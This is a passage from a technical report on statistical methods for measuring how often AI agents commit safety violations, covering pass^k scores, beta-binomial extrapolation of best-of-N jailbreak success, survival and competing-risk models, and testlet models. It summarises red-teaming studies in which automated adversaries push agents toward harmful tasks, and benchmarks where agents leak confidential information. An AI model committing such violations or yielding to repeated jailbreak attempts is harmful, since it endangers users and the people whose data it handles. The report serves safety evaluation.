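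To estimate the risk from queries outside the test, they convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it, and extend the line to the size of the deployment. In tests on harmful requests, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

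These forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The follow-up *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) makes the same assumption when comparing its results with the original method. Small changes to a query can have large effects. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewriting harmful queries changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A user who words the same job differently each day may therefore be giving the agent a different scenario each time.

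### Five attempts per task in BARC-Bench

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) applies pass^k to agent safety. Its 110 tasks are ordinary office requests that an agent can carry out in a harmful way. In one, a manager wants a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent must keep the reason out of a calendar that the whole company can read. An attempt is unsafe if the agent takes at least one harmful action. An agent that stops to ask the user for a decision passes if it has taken no harmful action before then.

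Each agent makes five attempts at every task. If v_ti is 1 when attempt i at task t is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and T is the set of tasks, the score is

safety pass^5 = (1/|T|) Σ_t 1[v_t1 = … = v_t5 = 0],

which is the share of tasks with no violation in any attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.7%, Claude Fable 5.1 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 9.1%.

The paper also reports the share of tasks with at least one safe attempt for the two lowest-scoring agents. Their order reverses on this measure, with DeepSeek at 51.8% and Gemini at 46.4%. Gemini was always safe on 26 tasks, sometimes safe on 25 and never safe on 59. DeepSeek was always safe on 10, sometimes safe on 47 and never safe on 53. DeepSeek's behavior therefore varied more between attempts. This would help a user who could discard the unsafe attempts, but users cannot take back a disclosure that colleagues have already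 read.

These counts also show that safe rates differ greatly between tasks. A task with mixed results has at most four safe attempts out of five, so Gemini's average safe rate cannot exceed 41.8%. Even if every task had that rate, independent attempts would all be safe on 1.3% of tasks, far below the 23.6% that Li and colleagues measured.

GPT-6 Astra's score means that it had at least one violation in five attempts on 27.3% of tasks. Its violation rate on a single attempt could be from 5.5%, if only one attempt on each of those tasks had a violation, to 27.3%, if all five did. The risk also depends on the type of task. When the request itself did not conflict with a safety boundary, Astra was safe on all five attempts for 96.4% of the 28 file tasks but only 65.6% of the 61 communication tasks.

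The scores do not estimate how often office agents cause harm in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol failed about two-thirds of its trial runs. This selection favours scenarios with a high chance of violation over those where an agent commits one once in a hundred runs. The 110 tasks are also not independent, since models generated 47 of them using the 63 hand-written ones as a guide, and two tasks may test the same decision in different settings.

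Grading errors affect pass^5 more than they affect an average. The verdicts of the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of 300 attempts. If a grader wrongly flagged 5% of safe attempts, independently each time, an agent that never did harm would have an average safe rate of 95% but a pass^5 of 77%.

### Predicting many runs from a few

A tester who has run each scenario four times needs a model to predict what would happen over 100 runs. The beta-binomial model assumes that the probabilities p_s follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Given p_s, the runs of a scenario are independent. The average violation rate is α/(α+β) and the intraclass correlation is 1/(α+β+1), so α and β together fix both how common violations are and how concentrated they are. The chance of k safe runs is

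pass^k = β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+k−1)/(α+β+k−1).

Each factor is the probability that the next run is safe, given that all earlier runs were safe. The factors rise towards 1 because a scenario that keeps producing safe runs is probably one of the safer ones. The same effect can make risk seem to fall over the steps of an episode.

The following table compares three agents with the same 4% violation rate.

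| Distribution of risk | ρ | pass^4 | pass^10 | pass^100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 4% risk | 0 | 85% | 66% | 2% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.12, β = 2.88 | 0.25 | 89% | 82% | 64% |
| 4% of scenarios always fail, the rest never do | 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the model to predict how often someone who repeats a harmful request up to N times will get at least one harmful reply. For large N, the product above simplifies, and the predicted share of requests that succeed at least once is

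1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks as N^(−α), so a larger α means that risk grows faster with repetition.

They estimate α and β from the number of successes for each request. This is better than first converting the counts to rates and fitting a curve to those, because the counts preserve how uncertain each rate is. Their preferred version takes only α from the fit and starts from the share of requests that had already succeeded within n attempts:

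1 − (1 − share after n) × (n/N)^α.

The test covered 159 requests and 12 combinations of target model, grader and method of varying the request. Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true rates, then used samples of 100 attempts to predict the result of 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's success rate in the sample as its true rate, was off by 12.0 points. It underestimates the risk because it gives any request that never succeeded in 100 attempts a zero probability of ever succeeding.

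Using only the overall average leads to the opposite error. In one combination, with GPT-4.1-mini as the target, the fitted values were α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, which imply an average success rate of 27% per attempt. If every request had that rate, all of them would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. The formula puts the share that succeed at 75.5%, and the measured share was 75.2%.

Models of this kind are also common in capability research. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a beta distribution to success rates on individual problems. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) adds a beta-binomial layer because a single predicted probability leaves out variation between questions.

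Feng and colleagues' method may be less accurate for agents that rarely break rules. They studied single replies from two older models, and most requests eventually succeeded. The beta distribution passed a statistical check of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the other three, unusually many requests had success rates near 0 or 1, as in the invented test. A beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so predicted risk always approaches 100% with enough attempts. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of requests can never succeed.

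The invented test has too few runs for a reliable prediction. Every scenario has either zero or four unsafe runs, so in the best-fitting distribution 4% of scenarios always fail and 96% never do. That distribution predicts that 4% of users will see a violation in 100 runs. But *V³AST-Bench* warns that zero or four unsafe runs out of four do not prove that an outcome is certain. If each of the 48 clean scenarios had a 1.5% risk, all 192 of their runs would still be clean about 5% of the time. With that risk, 79% of users would see a violation in 100 runs.

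### Measuring the variance between and within scenarios

Repeated runs let a tester estimate W, the variance between runs of the same scenario, and B, the variance between scenarios. If a scenario has R runs and a share p̂ of them are unsafe, its estimate of W is p̂(1−p̂) × R/(R−1), and the tester averages these estimates over all scenarios. The estimate of B is the variance of p̂ across scenarios minus W/R. In the invented test, W is 0 and B is 0.039. If eight scenarios had each failed once, W would be 0.04 and the estimate of B would be slightly below zero, which the tester would treat as zero.

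Subtracting W/R matters because scenario averages vary by chance even if all scenarios are equally risky. Mustahsan and colleagues calculated intraclass correlations for agents on two capability tests without this subtraction. With GPT-4o on the hardest questions of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, ρ fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. The missing subtraction probably explains part of the fall, because subtracting W/R makes little difference by 64 runs.

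With 64 runs, ρ ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. So in most cases, differences between questions accounted for at least half of the variance. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ρ as a sign of consistency and recommend using it to choose between agents of similar accuracy. But ρ also depends on how much the questions differ, so it can be a misleading measure of consistency.

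In their results on the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5 had a ρ of 0.629, about twice GPT-4o's, which they interpret as greater consistency. But the published variances imply that the run-to-run variance, W, was about 0.094 for GPT-5 and 0.043 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's results varied less between runs because it nearly always failed, with an accuracy of 6.6%. Similarly, in a safety test, an agent with the same tiny risk of a violation in every scenario has a ρ of zero, although it almost always behaves the same way. A tester should therefore report the average violation rate and W as well as ρ.

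### Dividing a budget between scenarios and runs

With S scenarios and R runs of each, the estimated average violation rate has variance B/S + W/(SR). Fixing the total number of runs, SR, fixes the second term, but using more scenarios still shrinks the first. The best design for estimating the average is therefore to run each scenario once and use as many scenarios as the budget allows, provided that preparing them uses none of that budget.

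In practice, someone has to write and check each scenario. Suppose that costs as much as c runs. The total cost is S(c + R), so for a fixed budget the variance is proportional to

(B + W/R)(c + R) = Bc + W + BR + Wc/R.

The last two terms are the only ones that depend on R, and their sum is smallest when BR = Wc/R. This gives

R = √(cW/B) = √(c(1−ρ)/ρ).

If a scenario costs as much as 50 runs, the tester should run each one about 12 times when ρ is 0.25 and about 4 times when ρ is 0.75. Fewer runs per scenario are needed when scenarios are cheaper or ρ is higher. The tester must still run some scenarios at least twice, because a single run of each gives no information about W.

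The calculation changes if the goal is to predict the risk from repeated use. Measuring pass^k directly takes at least k runs per scenario. Feng and colleagues also studied extrapolation with the beta-binomial model. In their simulations with a budget of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. On their real data, 80 requests with ten attempts each gave an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.4 points for 159 requests with five attempts each and 3.5 points for 40 requests with 20 attempts each.

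More runs help a tester find out which scenarios are dangerous. The average of R runs distinguishes scenarios with a reliability of B/(B + W/R), where B is the variance between scenarios and W is the variance between runs of the same scenario. A reliability of 1 means that all the variation in the averages reflects real differences. The same formula applies to different set-ups of an agent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) varied the instructions, time limit, model and two other settings of agents on scientific tasks, with five runs per set-up. In 42% of cases, the agent finished on some runs but not on others. Among runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, the set-up explained 46.1% of the variance in scores. One run therefore has a reliability of 0.46, and the average of five runs has a reliability of 0.81.

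### Models with more than two levels

Real tests often group scenarios into benchmarks and run them with several models and settings. A hierarchical model estimates the variation at every level at once. The *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, used a hierarchical model in its cybersecurity strand, which measured success on hacking challenges. Its separate strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information reported ordinary pass rates.

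The model treats the number of successes on each task as beta-binomial. In outline, the log-odds of success are a sum:

overall level + benchmark + task within benchmark + model + settings.

The settings are the token limit, the available tools, the prompt and the sampling temperature, and a further term allows temperature to affect the two models differently. The analysts used *partial pooling* for the models' effects, so each model's estimate also draws on data from the other, but with only two models there was little information to share. They also tried adding a level for the domain above the benchmark, which fitted the data slightly less well.

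The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success. Changing the prompt or removing individual tools made no significant difference, and a higher temperature reduced success for only one model. On one benchmark of 79 tasks, the models had mixed results across attempts on 49% and 57% of tasks. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, as the formula B/S + W/(SR) predicts once differences between tasks dominate.

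In a safety test, the levels of a multilevel model could be runs, scenarios and types of workplace. Partial pooling across scenarios would give a scenario with no violations in four runs a small positive estimated risk instead of zero. The size of that estimate would depend on the other scenarios and on the assumed distribution of risk across scenarios.

Additional scenarios cannot remove every source of error, however. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nine capability benchmarks from a public leaderboard, with about 30,000 runs. They asked how reliably each benchmark ranks the underlying models when agents also differ in their scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. With n_t tasks and n_a scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking is

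σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/n_t + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_t n_a)).

Here σ²_M is the variance of lasting differences between models, σ²_MT measures how much models' relative performance depends on the task, σ²_MA measures how much it depends on the scaffold, and σ²_e is the remaining variation. As the number of tasks grows, the σ²_MT and σ²_e terms in the denominator approach zero, but σ²_MA/n_a stays the same. Reliability therefore cannot exceed σ²_M/(σ²_M + σ²_MA/n_a), however many tasks the benchmark has.

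Most of the benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds. The reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994, because the scaffold's effect is part of what those rankings measure. A company that will deploy one fixed system can therefore get a reliable comparison of systems from a test that provides little information about the underlying models.

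Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading the same total number of tasks over several benchmarks to rank models across many kinds of task. They project that using all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of the rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. The scores themselves were substantially less reliable than the rankings. The leaderboard had few repeated runs of the same combination of model, scaffold and task, so the analysis cannot separate random variation between runs from effects specific to a combination. The estimates of scaffold effects are also uncertain because each benchmark had so few scaffolds.

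## Time to the first violation

An episode verdict is the same whether an agent deletes a protected file at step 2 or at step 19. The timing matters to a company deciding how long an agent may work without a check, and it affects how a tester should count episodes that stop early. Survival analysis, developed for data such as patients' survival times, models the time until an event, which here is the first violation in an episode.

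### Hazard, survival and censoring

Let T be the step at which the first violation occurs. The *hazard* at step t is the chance that it occurs there, given that none has occurred before:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t).

The *survival curve*, S(t) = P(T > t), is the chance that an episode is still clean after step t. A clean episode has to get through each step in turn, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

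Each factor is conditional on there being no earlier violation, so the formula holds however the steps depend on each other. In the invented test, h(12) is 8/200, or 4%, and every other hazard is zero, so S(20) is 96%. The violations at steps 13 to 16 do not affect S(20) because they are not first violations.

An episode is *censored* if observation ends before a violation occurs, so the tester knows only a minimum value for T. The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the survival curve from both complete and censored episodes. At each step, it divides the number of first violations by the size of the *risk set*, the episodes still under observation with no earlier violation. It then combines these ratios using the formula above.

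If the tester had stopped the fourth run of every scenario after step 10 to save money, two of the eight unsafe episodes would have ended before their first violation.

| Steps | Episodes at risk | First violations | Hazard | Survival at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 200 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 11 | 150 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 12 | 150 | 6 | 4% | 96% |
| 13 to 20 | 144 | 0 | 0% | 96% |

The estimate matches the full test. Counting the 50 shortened episodes as safe would have given a violation rate of 6/200, or 3%. Leaving them out happens to give the right answer here, but it would overstate the risk if some of these episodes had broken the rule before the cut and stayed in the data.

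Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate the standard error of a Kaplan-Meier curve, assumes independent episodes and gives 1.6 percentage points at step 20. Resampling whole scenarios gives 2.8 points, the same as for the episode rate in the full test.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, apply the method to tests in which an automated adversary tries to get tool-using agents to carry out harmful tasks. They measure time as the number of strategies the adversary has tried, each of which can take up to ten turns. Testing stopped at the first success or after ten strategies, so a task with no success is censored at ten. They plot 1 − S, which they call a discovery curve, and add up its ten values to get a single score. Two agents with the same success rate can have different scores. If the adversary succeeds on half the tasks by the tenth strategy, the score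 can be anywhere from 0.5, if every success comes at the last strategy, to 5, if every success comes at the first.

The 176 prompts in this test cover 44 harmful behaviours, each worded four ways. Greenwood's formula treats the prompts as independent, so the error bands around the curves are probably too narrow.

### A regression for the hazard

To find out what raises or lowers the hazard, a tester can build a table with one row for each step of each episode, up to the first violation or the end of observation. The outcome is 1 in the row with the first violation and 0 in all others. The full invented test gives 192 × 20 + 8 × 12 = 3,936 rows, eight of them with a 1. A logistic regression on these rows fits

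log[h(t)/(1 − h(t))] = α_t + βx,

where α_t sets the baseline for step t, x describes the episode (for example, which prompt the agent received) and β is the effect of x.

Treating the rows as separate observations is legitimate here, although it may look like the mistake described earlier in this report. The probability that an episode has its first violation at step 12 is (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(11)) × h(12), and logistic regression calculates the same product from the episode's twelve rows. This follows from the definition of the hazard and does not require independent steps. Runs of the same scenario still resemble each other, however, so the tester still needs standard errors clustered by scenario.

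The invented test is too small for the full model. Nineteen of its 20 steps have no first violations, so their estimated baselines would diverge to minus infinity. A tester would have to group steps or assume that the baseline changes smoothly from step to step.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) had enough data for both methods. In 84,540 episodes of up to 20 steps, an agent chose at each step whether to claim a small reward, which ended the episode, or wait for a larger one. Claiming early broke no rule, so it was not a violation. About 6.2% of agents claimed at the first step and 17.6% at some point. The 17.6% seems to be an average over experimental conditions, because the 14,025 early claims make up 16.6% of all episodes.

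These percentages imply a hazard of 6.2% at the first step and about 0.7% on average at each of the other 19. A constant hazard of just under 1% would give the same total. An operator who knew only the total could not tell whether to watch the agent closely at the start or throughout.

The average also hides differences between models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazards, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 mostly failed early, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small also had a late rise. In the regression, agents with a child persona had 8.65 times the odds of claiming at any given step compared with agents with an adult persona. Letting agents see their peers' choices made almost no difference. However, the regression has no term for groups of agents that saw each other's choices, so its p-values may be too small.

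Talokar and colleagues use a Cox model, which multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor for each condition without assuming a shape for the baseline. They give each harmful goal its own baseline, so the model compares languages within the same goal, and differences in difficulty between goals do not appear as effects of language. Relative to English, Qwen3-Next had a lower risk per strategy in Telugu (95% interval for the hazard ratio 0.44 to 0.74), and Gemini 3 Flash had a higher risk in Urdu (1.18 to 2.08). Only five of the 18 intervals excluded 1, and among those five the direction of the effect differed between models. This is weak support for the common belief that safety training fails more often in languages with less training data.

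### Episodes that end for other reasons

In the table above, the tester cut episodes off for reasons unrelated to the agent, but real episodes usually end because the agent finishes, refuses or gives up. An agent that has stopped can no longer break the rule, so no data are missing. Statisticians call such an ending a *competing event*.

Suppose that 100 of the 192 clean episodes in the invented test finish the job and stop after step 10. The other 100 of the test's 200 episodes continue, and eight of them have their first violation at step 12. If the tester treats the finished episodes as censored, the hazard at step 12 and the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the violation rate are both 8%, but only 4% of all episodes contain a violation. The 8% is a valid estimate of the share that would have had a violation if no episode could end early, but only if the finished episodes would have faced the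 same hazard as the others. This assumption is doubtful, since an agent that finishes in ten steps probably had an easier job. It is even more doubtful for episodes that end in a refusal, because an agent may refuse precisely when it notices a danger.

The remedy is to give each ending its own hazard. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, does this for three endings: completing the task, stopping safely, and having an effect outside the limits the operator set. If e_t is the hazard of a violation at step t and h_t is the total hazard of all endings, the share of episodes that end in a violation within K steps is

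F(K) = Σ_t e_t × (1 − h_1) × … × (1 − h_{t−1}), for t from 1 to K.

This is the *cumulative incidence*. Each term is the chance that the episode is still running at step t multiplied by the chance that it then ends in a violation. If some episodes are censored, the Aalen-Johansen estimator replaces the hazards with observed shares, as Kaplan-Meier does for a single type of event. If the tester observes every episode to its end, the result is the share of episodes with a violation.

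If the hazards are constant, the probability of a violation within K attempts is (e/h) × [1 − (1−h)^K], where e is the hazard of violation and h is the combined hazard of violation and completion. In Bouke's example, which has ten attempts and equal hazards of violation and completion, this probability is 9.2% if both hazards are 1% and 44.6% if both are 10%. Treating completions as censored would raise the second figure to 65.1%.

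An agent with a lower hazard of violation at each step can still have more episodes that end in a violation. Suppose agent A has a 1% chance of a violation and a 4% chance of a safe stop at each step, while agent B has a 0.5% chance of each. Neither ever finishes the task. Within 20 steps, 12.8% of A's episodes and 9.1% of B's end in a violation. Within 100 steps, the figures are 19.9% for A and 31.7% for B, because B is less likely to stop safely and so is at risk for more steps. A test with a short step limit may therefore rank the agents in the wrong order for long tasks.

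We can also use the formula to choose a step limit. If each step has a 0.1% hazard of a violation and a 2% hazard of another ending, a limit of 11 steps keeps the risk of a violation below 1%, compared with 4.8% without a limit. This works only if the hazards are constant and do not depend on the limit.

*SafetyDrift* leaves out competing endings. Its Markov chain has a permanent state for a violation but none for a finished task, so it implies that every agent will eventually break the rules. That prediction describes agents that never finish their work. In the recorded runs, only 4 of 90 system administration episodes and 2 of 67 debugging episodes contained a violation.

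#### Step limits and refusals

A step limit can count as censoring or as an ending. If the tester wants to know the risk over 100 steps but stops every episode at 20, the episodes with no violation by then are censored. If the deployed agent will have the same limit of 20, reaching it is an ending like any other, because no violation can follow. Bouke adds that the limit must not depend on how the episode is going. A cap on cost could fail to meet this condition, since an agent in difficulty may spend more per step and reach the cap sooner. An agent that knows its limit may also act differently as the limit approaches, in which case the estimates are valid only for that limit.

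*SABER* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, counts a run as harmful if the agent raises a safety concern only after breaking a rule, and reports these late refusals separately. A tester who looked only at how each run ended would record them as safe stops.

Sometimes the agent tries to stop but cannot. Bouke describes a test in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task and, when a misconfiguration kept it running, tried seven more times. A log that records only how runs end would not show a safe stop here, although the agent was clearly inclined to stop.

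Most published tests lack the records for such an analysis. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of multi-step agents from January 2025 to September 2026. In 79 of them, the results did not distinguish running out of budget from failing. Only 20 recorded both safe stops and violations as separate outcomes, and none supplied everything the full model needs. A tester who has the records can fit all the hazards at once with multinomial logistic regression. *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis* (2022) notes that most statistical software can run this regression.

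### Later steps come from the survivors

When episodes stop at their first violation, the safer scenarios make up a growing share of those that reach the later steps.

Differences between scenarios alone can make the overall hazard fall over time, even when the hazard within each scenario is constant. Suppose the hazard is 10% per step in half of all scenarios and 1% in the other half. The overall hazard at step 1 is 5.5%. About 14% of the episodes in the riskier scenarios and 83% of those in the safer ones reach step 20 without a violation, so the overall hazard at that step is 2.3%.

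A similar mixture appears among real violations in *SafetyDrift*. Across all tasks, agents in a "mild" risk state had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 30% for agents in a "critical" state. This is partly because mild states were especially common in communication and research tasks, where every run ended in a violation. Within each type of task, agents in higher risk states were more likely to commit a violation.

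#### Length as a clue to the outcome

The length of an episode can reveal its outcome if one outcome ends the episode. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, analysed 7,525 conversations in which an automated adversary tried to make a model produce forbidden content. An attempt ended when it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, and otherwise ran for the full eight turns. A classifier separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.991. It did equally well when Ozmen and Majumdar withheld the number of turns, because other measures, such as the total change in wording from message to message, also grow with length.

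They then kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut each one to that length. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, so most of the classifier's apparent performance had come from conversation length. But this step also reduced the share of successful attempts from 69.6% in the full set to 21.9% in the 2,926 conversations that remained. The smaller set contains nearly all the failures but only about an eighth of the successes, those that took unusually long. A classifier tested on it may perform differently on attempts that succeed quickly.

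Task difficulty can bias comparisons of run length even without such a stopping rule. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs of coding agents were 13% to 83% longer than successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared runs on the same task and found that successful runs were longer on average. Hard tasks lead to both longer runs and more failures, which explains the first result. The second result is ambiguous because the successes and failures came from different agents, and the more capable agents may take more steps.

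#### A protective effect that may be selection

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studies how long nine models stick to a correct answer when a user keeps challenging it. The event is the first answer that departs from the correct one, and conversations without one are censored after eight challenges. The data cover 36,951 turns and measure consistency, not safety.

The risk rose sharply when a user's message differed greatly in meaning from the previous one, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. A larger total of such changes since the start was associated with a lower hazard, and Li and colleagues conclude that models adapt to a shifting conversation. But the total stops growing when the conversation ends, so longer conversations have more time to reach a high total.

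The Cox model reduces this problem by comparing conversations at the same turn. Li and colleagues confirm the result with a model of the waiting time, in which a higher total multiplies survival time by 1.4 to 2.6, and they take this as evidence against a statistical artefact. However, that model uses one summary of drift for the whole conversation. If the summary covers every turn up to the failure, conversations that survive longer will have higher totals, and the check has the same problem it is meant to rule out. Li and colleagues also report that conversations in the top quarter of total change failed sooner than others, after a median of 4.2 rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

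Another weakness of their Cox model is that it assumes a factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every turn. A statistical test rejected this assumption for the change between consecutive messages. The hazard ratio of 4.7 is therefore an average over turns, and the effect at a given turn may be larger or smaller.

Even without early stopping, a comparison can confound time with content. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) counts violations as agents work through a stream of emails in date order, and cautions that the running total reflects changes in the emails as well as any effect of the agents' growing memory. Shuffling the order of scenarios between runs would help separate the effect of memory from that of the emails.

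### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

A debate about agents' capabilities shows how easy it is to infer the wrong process from a curve. Kwa and colleagues, at the research organisation METR, measured how agents' success rates fall as tasks take humans longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard of failure per minute of human time. The chance of success would then halve each time a task's length grew by a fixed amount, and doubling the length would square the chance of success. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time.

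In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew this hypothesis after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted the Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls with time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

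The data contain one outcome per run and do not record when the agent failed within a task. The points at different lengths come from different tasks. Ord warned in a 2025 footnote that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, an average over tasks will appear to have a falling hazard even if each task's hazard is constant.

Zhao (2026) proved this warning correct in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. METR fits the curve S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/t₅₀)^β), where t₅₀ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If β is at most 1, a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce exactly this curve. More generally, if every task has a Weibull hazard with the same shape k, multiplied by a difficulty factor that varies between tasks, any k of at least β can produce the same curve. With β at 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k =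 1) or rising (k = 2), and an analyst with only one run per task could not distinguish these cases, however many tasks the data covered. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards, a standard Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, which an analyst would have read as a strongly falling hazard.

#### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once helps because runs of the same task share its difficulty. In Zhao's model, a task with difficulty Z succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Two independent runs both succeed with probability

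exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k),

which is the chance that a single run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every Z, so it also holds for the average over tasks. If the hazard is constant, two successes on one-hour tasks are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. If k is 2, the equivalent task takes only 1.4 hours, and if k is 0.5 it takes four. An analyst can therefore estimate k from the horizontal distance between the curve for one run and the curve for two, which is pass^k with two runs plotted against task length.

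Zhao applied this to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For some of the most capable models, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard. In the analysis that used only pairs of runs from separate batches, they did so for all five such models in the older data release and three of five in the newer one. This result is fragile, because when Zhao restricted the newer data to tasks that humans had completed while being timed, none of the ten most capable models had an interval that excluded a constant hazard in favour of a rising one.

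### The same steps in a longer task

Even with repeated runs, an analyst can interpret k as a change in risk during a task only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. Zhao calls this the *prefix assumption*. If long tasks have harder opening steps, success falls faster with length, and the analyst will mistake this for a hazard that rises during the task. The analyst usually can't detect this error from results recorded only at the end of each task. Zhao proves that if lengthening a task never makes its early steps easier, some model that satisfies the assumption will always fit such results perfectly.

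To test the assumption directly, Zhao gave models a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. The 24-step version of each problem was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning enabled, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the problem continued to step 48, a difference of 15.5 percentage points (interval 10.7 to 20.1). On those first 24 steps, the model did worse in the longer version on 65 problems, better on 17 and equally well on 18.

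Because each problem appears at both lengths, differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain the gap. Under the assumption, each problem's difference would be as likely to favour one length as the other. Zhao tested this by randomly flipping the signs of the differences 20,000 times, and the resulting average was almost never as large as the real one. Three further experiments on new problems found a gap in the same direction. In one, a different model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 points worse on its first 48 steps when the task continued to step 96.

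In a follow-up with Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the input. Longer problems have longer lists of numbers, and lengthening the lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points even when the model had to report only the first 24 results. Asking for more results without changing the lists had little effect. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the difference.

The experiments also provide evidence about how the hazard changes within a run, without relying on the prefix assumption. If the average hazard per step does not increase, the chance of getting all 48 steps right is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. On the 48-step problems, it was far lower than that. The hazard must therefore have increased for at least some problems, whereas the Weibull fits suggested that it declined.

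#### From errors to violations

These experiments measure mistakes in one kind of arithmetic by two open-weight models that used no tools. They do not measure safety violations, but the proofs apply to any event that ends a clean run, including a violation. A falling hazard in a pooled safety test is not evidence that an agent becomes safer the longer it works, and it does not justify relaxing supervision late in a task.

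Safety test logs normally record the step of each violation, so a safety tester has more to work with than an analyst of METR's data. With several runs per scenario, the tester can examine the hazard within each scenario. In the invented test, the overall hazard at step 12 is 4%, but it is 100% in two scenarios and zero in the other 48.

The prefix assumption matters whenever someone uses a short test to judge an agent that will do longer jobs. In Zhao's first experiment, the error rate was 13% in the short version and 28% on the same steps in the long version. Whether violation rates differ in the same way is an open question, but an agent with a much longer file list would plausibly overlook an entry on the keep list more often.

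The file-store tester could check this by preparing each scenario in two versions, one with the original folders and one that adds more folders to clear afterwards. The tester would then compare only violations in the original folders. An agent chooses its own steps, so step 20 may fall at a different point in the work in each version. A better checkpoint is the point when the agent has dealt with the last of the original folders, provided that both versions make it work through them in the same order. The tester would need to treat runs that end before the checkpoint like other competing endings, since a longer job may also make the agent more likely to give up.

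## Testlet models and their limits

Clustered standard errors widen the interval around an agent's pass rate, but they do not put agents that ran different scenarios on a common scale or show which steps are hardest. Psychologists built models that do both for exams, and they also had to deal with dependence, because several exam questions are often about the same text.

### Traits, items and local independence

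*Item response theory* explains each answer by a trait of the test taker and the properties of the question, which psychologists call an item. In the two-parameter logistic model, a test taker with trait level θ answers item j correctly with probability

P_j(θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−a_j(θ − b_j))).

The difficulty b_j is the trait level at which this probability is 50%. The discrimination a_j determines how steeply the probability rises around that level. In a safety test the safe response counts as correct, so a high θ means a strong tendency to behave safely.

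*Position* (2025) points out that two AI models with the same accuracy can get different estimates of the trait θ, because items with high discrimination carry more weight.

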